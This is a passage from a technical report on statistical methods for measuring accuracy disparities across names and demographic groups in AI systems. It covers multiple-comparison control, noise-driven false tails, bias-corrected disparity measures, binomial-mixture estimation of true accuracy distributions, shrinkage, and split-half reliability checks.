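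Running fewer tests also helps. Each system can first be tested once for any difference among the eight groups, which reduces 168 tests to six. Pairwise comparisons follow only where that test finds a difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach to comparing language models, using a single overall test and treating the evaluation questions as a random effect. In a comparison of six models, this approach changed which claims about their ranking the data supported. The researchers' first attempt also showed that the result depends on specifying the random effects correctly.

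The problem is worse when a tester searches for the worst-served group, since small groups produce extreme averages by chance. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, compared how well image classifiers recognised objects in photographs from different continents. Many of the largest gaps were for objects with few photographs, so they removed objects with fewer than 30 photographs per group.

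Herron and colleagues found something similar in speech recognition. When they divided speakers by several characteristics at once, Whisper had its highest error rate on a subgroup of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it did much better on Native Hawaiian speakers as a whole than on Black speakers. They warn that searching through such narrow groups raises the risk of wrong conclusions. A tester with enough data can use half of the speakers to look for the worst group and the other half to measure its gap.

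### Is the list a sample?

Everything so far assumes that the names or speakers are a random sample from a larger population. Sometimes they are the whole population of interest. If a company wants to know whether its phone system recognises the names of its 40 current employees, it can test all 40. The share of names with accuracy below 0.5 then needs no confidence band for the choice of names, because none were left out. The company would need that band to predict how the system will handle people it hires later.

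If a tester draws 15 names at random from a group of only 60, the standard error of the average is about 13% smaller than the usual formula gives, because the sample includes a quarter of the group.

Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that researchers must treat their materials as a sample because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. This is clearly true of templates. It is nearly true of first names, since the Florida data alone contained almost half a million first names.

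But many name lists are neither complete nor random. Researchers pick names that are typical of a group, which usually means common and strongly associated with it. Schuurman (2011) summarises a similar objection to Clark's argument, that experimenters often don't choose their words at random. If they match the words carefully across conditions, chance differences between them matter much less, and treating them as random samples can be too strict.

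Matching has the same advantage in a name test. Suppose a tester forms 15 pairs of names, one from each group, with similar length, frequency and number of tokens. The permutation test can then swap labels only within pairs, which removes much of the variation unrelated to the groups. If the system does better on group A's name in 12 of the 15 pairs, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.035.

That result applies only to the names on the list, so it doesn't show how the system handles names that nobody would have picked as typical. Those names are often rare, and later tests found rare names in the lower tail. Adding more typical names would only narrow the band around the curve for typical names.

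A tester who wants to describe the whole group should draw names at random from a register, for example 25 from each quarter of a list ranked by frequency. A hand-picked list is enough to show that a system treats two sets of names differently. For the 2020 lists, the half-width of 0.35 is best read as a minimum, because it accounts for the small number of names but not for how people chose them.

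## How noisy scores create false tails

Testing more names narrows the confidence band around a group's ECDF, but each name's score still depends partly on chance. A name that a system recognises in 90% of all suitable sentences can score 0.70 in a test of ten sentences. The lower tail of a measured curve therefore includes names that scored low by chance as well as names that the system handles badly.

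Suppose every name in a large group has a true accuracy of exactly 0.90, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of sentences. The true ECDF is a single step at 0.90. If the trials are independent, the test produces this instead:

| Trials per name | Names scoring 0.70 or less | Mean score of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 0.82 |
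| 100 | practically none | 0.84 |

If one group has 100 trials per name and another has 10, the second group will have a longer tail even if the system serves both equally well. Trial counts can easily differ like this in recordings or messages from real users, because some people say more than others. The mean of the worst tenth is especially sensitive to this noise. Even with 100 trials per name, it is 0.06 too low, because selecting the lowest scores also selects names that scored low by chance.

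*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) examines whether some dog litters have a higher chance of male puppies than others, using Norwegian data on about 8,000 litters. The share of males varies a lot from litter to litter, but the data were indistinguishable from what we would see if every puppy had an even chance of being male.

### How much of the spread is chance

A name's measured accuracy is its true accuracy a plus an error. With t independent trials, the error averages zero and has a variance of a(1 − a)/t. To get the variance of the measured accuracies, square each one's deviation from the group mean. This gives the squared true deviation, the squared error and twice the product of the two. The product averages zero, because the error averages zero whatever the true accuracy is. That leaves

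variance of measured accuracies = variance of true accuracies + average of a(1 − a)/t

The true accuracies are unknown, but score × (1 − score) / (t − 1) is an unbiased estimate of each name's sampling variance. In the five-name test from the start of the report, with 20 sentences per name, the calculation gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the scores | 0.0033 | 0.0513 |
| Average sampling variance | 0.0033 | 0.0063 |
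| Estimated variance of true accuracies | 0 | 0.0450 |

Group A's scores run from 0.85 to 1.00, which is about the spread that chance would typically produce among five names with identical true accuracies. Most of group B's spread reflects real differences in accuracy between names. Five names give only a rough estimate of a variance, but B3's score of 0.40 is far too low to be bad luck for a name with a true accuracy of 0.90.

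### Disparity measures that come out too high

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved the same equation for gaps between demographic groups, with groups in place of names and people in place of sentences. They studied six measures of how much a model's performance differs across many groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them and the average distance from the mean. They proved that three of the measures are too high on average, and simulations showed the same for all six.

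Noise inflates the average distance from the mean. If every group has the same true accuracy, the true distance is zero, so an error in either direction can only increase the measured distance. These increases don't cancel when the distances are averaged, though the errors would partly cancel in an average of the accuracies.

The simulations split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the bias grew as the groups got smaller. A model could therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true variation is the same. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys in which ignoring estimation error also led testers to make the opposite mistake of overlooking small but real disparities in large groups.

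The plain bootstrap makes the upward bias worse. It redraws people within each group, which adds a second round of chance to scores that already contain the first. For a name with a true accuracy of 0.90 and ten trials, the variance of the redrawn score is

2 × a(1 − a)/t − a(1 − a)/t² = 0.0171

compared with 0.0090 for the original score. In a group made up of such names, the share scoring 0.70 or less would rise from 7% to about 14%. Redrawing whole names with all their trials avoids the second round of chance but leaves the first in place.

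Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" estimator, which subtracts both rounds from the variance of each redrawn dataset. They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups and 5,000 people. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance between groups:

| True accuracies | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
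| All equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also trained a model to predict which people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Without correction, the intervals indicated that the share of high earners the model identified differed by race and by age. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. The model may still work better for some groups than others. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, which is too little to tell. Testers often drop such small groups, and Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise the people in them.

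### Estimating the curve of true accuracies

A corrected variance can't distinguish a few names that fail badly from many that fail slightly. Telling them apart requires the whole distribution of true accuracies, which a tester can estimate even when no name has enough trials for a precise score.

Tian and colleagues explain the idea with coins. Suppose someone flips many coins twice each, and about a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, and half once each way. Almost all the coins must be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. The counts over all the coins therefore show how much the coins differ, even though two flips give very little information about any one coin.

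The usual model is a binomial mixture. Each name draws a true accuracy from an unknown distribution, then gets each of its t trials right with that probability. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, study the distribution that makes the observed scores most probable. In practice, a tester can find it as follows:

1. Count how many names got 0, 1, 2 and so on up to t trials right. Call these counts n₀ to nₜ.
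2. List possible true accuracies, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and start by giving each an equal share of the names.
3. Calculate the share of names that should get s trials right. For each possible accuracy p, multiply its share of names by the binomial probability C(t, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ᵗ⁻ˢ, then add up the results to get h(s).
4. Divide the names with each score among the possible accuracies, in proportion to how much each one contributed to h(s). The totals become the new shares.
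5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sum of nₛ × log h(s) over all scores stops rising. Adding up the final shares from the left gives the estimated ECDF.

For example, suppose 1,000 names have ten trials each, and 349 get all ten right, 387 get nine, 194 get eight, 57 get seven and 13 get six or fewer. We would expect these counts if every name had a true accuracy of 0.90. If instead 5% of the names had a true accuracy of 0.50 and the rest had 0.92, the average would be nearly the same, but we would expect about 47 names to get six or fewer right. The data contain only 13, so the method would reject a tail of that size.

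### How well the estimate works

Vinayak and colleagues measured error by the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true distributions. When the number of trials, t, is small, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The error of the raw curve shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, however many names there are. Quadrupling the trials therefore cuts the maximum-likelihood error to a quarter, but the raw curve's error only to a half.

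"Few" here means at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the number of names. With more trials, the estimate still improves on the raw curve over a wide range, but by less. The results also require a large number of names, so they give little reason to trust the estimate on lists of 15.

The number of trials per name also limits what any method can recover. A method can recover only the average accuracy from one trial per name, and the average and variance from two. Each further trial adds one more feature of the distribution, so different curves can fit the same scores equally well. Tian and colleagues prove that with t trials per name, every method has a worst-case expected error above 1/(4t). With ten trials that is 0.025, as large as the error from misplacing 5% of the names by 0.50, so the estimate can still get a small tail wrong.

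Estimates from real data can be more accurate than the worst case. Tian and colleagues tested a related method on 25,156 airline flights. Each flight had at least 50 records of whether it left at least 15 minutes late. Using only six or ten records per flight, they closely reproduced the distribution of delay rates from the full records.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, applied a similar maximum-likelihood method to 76 first names on fictitious job applications. Each name's score was the share of its applications that led an employer to make contact. The names fell into four groups by race and sex. Within each group, chance could explain the differences between names (the smallest p-value was 0.24), so a gap between two names in the same group was probably noise. Without using any group labels, the method placed two large clusters of names at contact rates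 of 22.6% and 24.4%. This 1.8-point gap is close to the 2.1-point gap between Black and White names.

*Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters with Trial Heterogeneity* (Lee, Baćak and Kennedy, 2026; first released in 2025) extends the theory to the common case where items have different numbers of trials. Its error bounds depend on the harmonic mean of the trial numbers, which is strongly influenced by small values. If 18 names have 100 trials and two have five, the harmonic mean is 34. If half of the names have 100 and half have five, it is below 10, although the ordinary mean is 52.5. A few items with little data therefore do limited harm to the estimate, but many can make it inaccurate.

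Lee and colleagues use a smoothing method rather than maximum likelihood. This method assumes that the true accuracies have a smooth distribution, so it would blur a small cluster of names with low accuracy.

### Why shrinking the scores doesn't recover the curve

A common way to deal with noisy scores is to move each one towards the group mean:

shrunken score = w × measured score + (1 − w) × group mean

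w = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

Shrinkage moves noisier scores further toward the mean. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, explains that a version of this method reduces the total squared error for three or more items under fairly general conditions. Shrinkage is a good way to estimate many accuracies at once, but a plot of the shrunken scores has tails that are too short.

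If a group's true accuracies have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and each name has ten trials, the average sampling variance is 0.008, so w, the weight on each measured score, is 0.56. The true standard deviation lies between that of the measured scores (0.13) and that of the shrunken scores (0.07). A name with a true accuracy of 0.30 would get a shrunken score of about 0.57 on average, so shrinkage hides the names that a tail analysis is meant to find.

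Shrinkage can also reverse the false difference in tails that unequal testing creates. With 100 trials per name, the shrunken scores in this example would have a standard deviation of 0.096. A group with ten trials per name would appear to have the shorter tail, although the true distributions are the same.

Spreading the shrunken scores back out can correct their mean and variance, but according to *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011), the result can still fit poorly when the true distribution is strongly skewed. Accuracies are usually skewed, with most names near 1 and a few far below.

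### Where template tests break the assumptions

The binomial model assumes that trials are independent. In a template test, all the names go into the same sentences, so a hard sentence lowers many scores at once.

Suppose a test has ten templates, and the system gets the same nine right and the same one wrong for every name. All the names score 0.90, with no spread. A template that is hard for every name moves the whole curve to the left and doesn't create a tail. The binomial formula still gives a sampling variance of 0.009, and subtracting that from the observed variance of zero overcorrects. In a less extreme test, the same mistake would remove some of the real differences between names.

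Near-copies of a sentence make scores look less noisy than they are. Suppose 100 sentences are ten patterns, each filled in ten ways, and the result for a name depends only on the pattern. The test then has only ten independent trials per name, so 7% of names with a true accuracy of 0.90 could score 0.70 or less. If results within a pattern instead have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 sentences give as much information as about 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 18 independent ones. The millions of template sentences in the 2020 name test have the same problem.

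One of Tian and colleagues' own examples has a similar weakness. They treat the results of eight presidential elections in 3,116 US counties as independent trials of each county's political leaning. But every county voted in the same eight elections, and a national swing can move many counties together.

For the variance, a tester can fix both problems with a table that has a row for each name and a column for each template. Each cell holds the average over near-copies. With R names and C templates,

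noise = sum of (cell − name average − template average + overall average)² / ((R − 1)(C − 1))

The variance to subtract is then noise / C. In the example with one impossible template, the noise is zero, so the formula subtracts nothing. The formula still assumes that the templates are independent. Estimating the whole curve would require a model that gives each template its own difficulty.

The standard methods also assume that an item's accuracy is unrelated to its number of trials. Walters warns that ordinary shrinkage may perform poorly when the two are related. In a news archive, for instance, rare names have few trials and may also have low true accuracy.

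### Simple safeguards

The easiest protection is to give every item the same number of trials, in the same sentences where possible. If the data already have unequal numbers, the tester can randomly draw the same number of trials for each item and replot the curves. This discards data but shows whether the longer tail was due to fewer trials. Equal trial counts don't remove the false tail from either curve, and a group with a lower average will still have noisier scores. With ten trials, the standard error is 0.095 at a true accuracy of 0.90 and 0.145 at 0.70.

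A tester can retest the lowest-scoring items on new sentences. If five of 100 names have a true accuracy of 0.50 and the other 95 have 0.92, about nine names will score 0.70 or less in a first test of ten sentences each. About four of those nine will be 0.92 names that scored low by chance. In a second test of the nine, nearly all the 0.50 names will score 0.70 or less again, but the 0.92 names almost never will.

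The retest should use only the new scores, because averaging both tests would keep some of the bad luck that put the names on the list. If the first test picked out the worst tenth, its mean for those names is, on average, too low as an estimate for the true worst tenth. The retest mean is too high, because the first test will have missed some of the worst names. The two means therefore give a range for the true worst tenth's mean.

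When new sentences aren't available, a tester can split the existing trials in half at random and compare each item's two scores. A correlation near zero means that the differences between items are mostly noise. Each half has only half the trials, so the Spearman-Brown formula converts the correlation r between halves into the reliability of the full test:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences. In the shrinkage example, the expected correlation between halves is 0.38, which gives a reliability of 0.56, the same as w.

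*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this check to language models. Each benchmark question's score is how much irrelevant text changes a model's accuracy on it, based on 20 trials with the text and 20 without. The correlation between halves averaged 0.73 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro and 0.50 on another, HLE. These correspond to reliabilities of about 0.84 and 0.67, so roughly a third of the variation in scores between HLE questions was noise.

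One random split can give an unusually high or low correlation, so *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) averages the correlation over 20 splits. In a name test, the split should keep all versions of a template in the same half. Otherwise the two halves will share errors, and the scores will look more reliable than they are.
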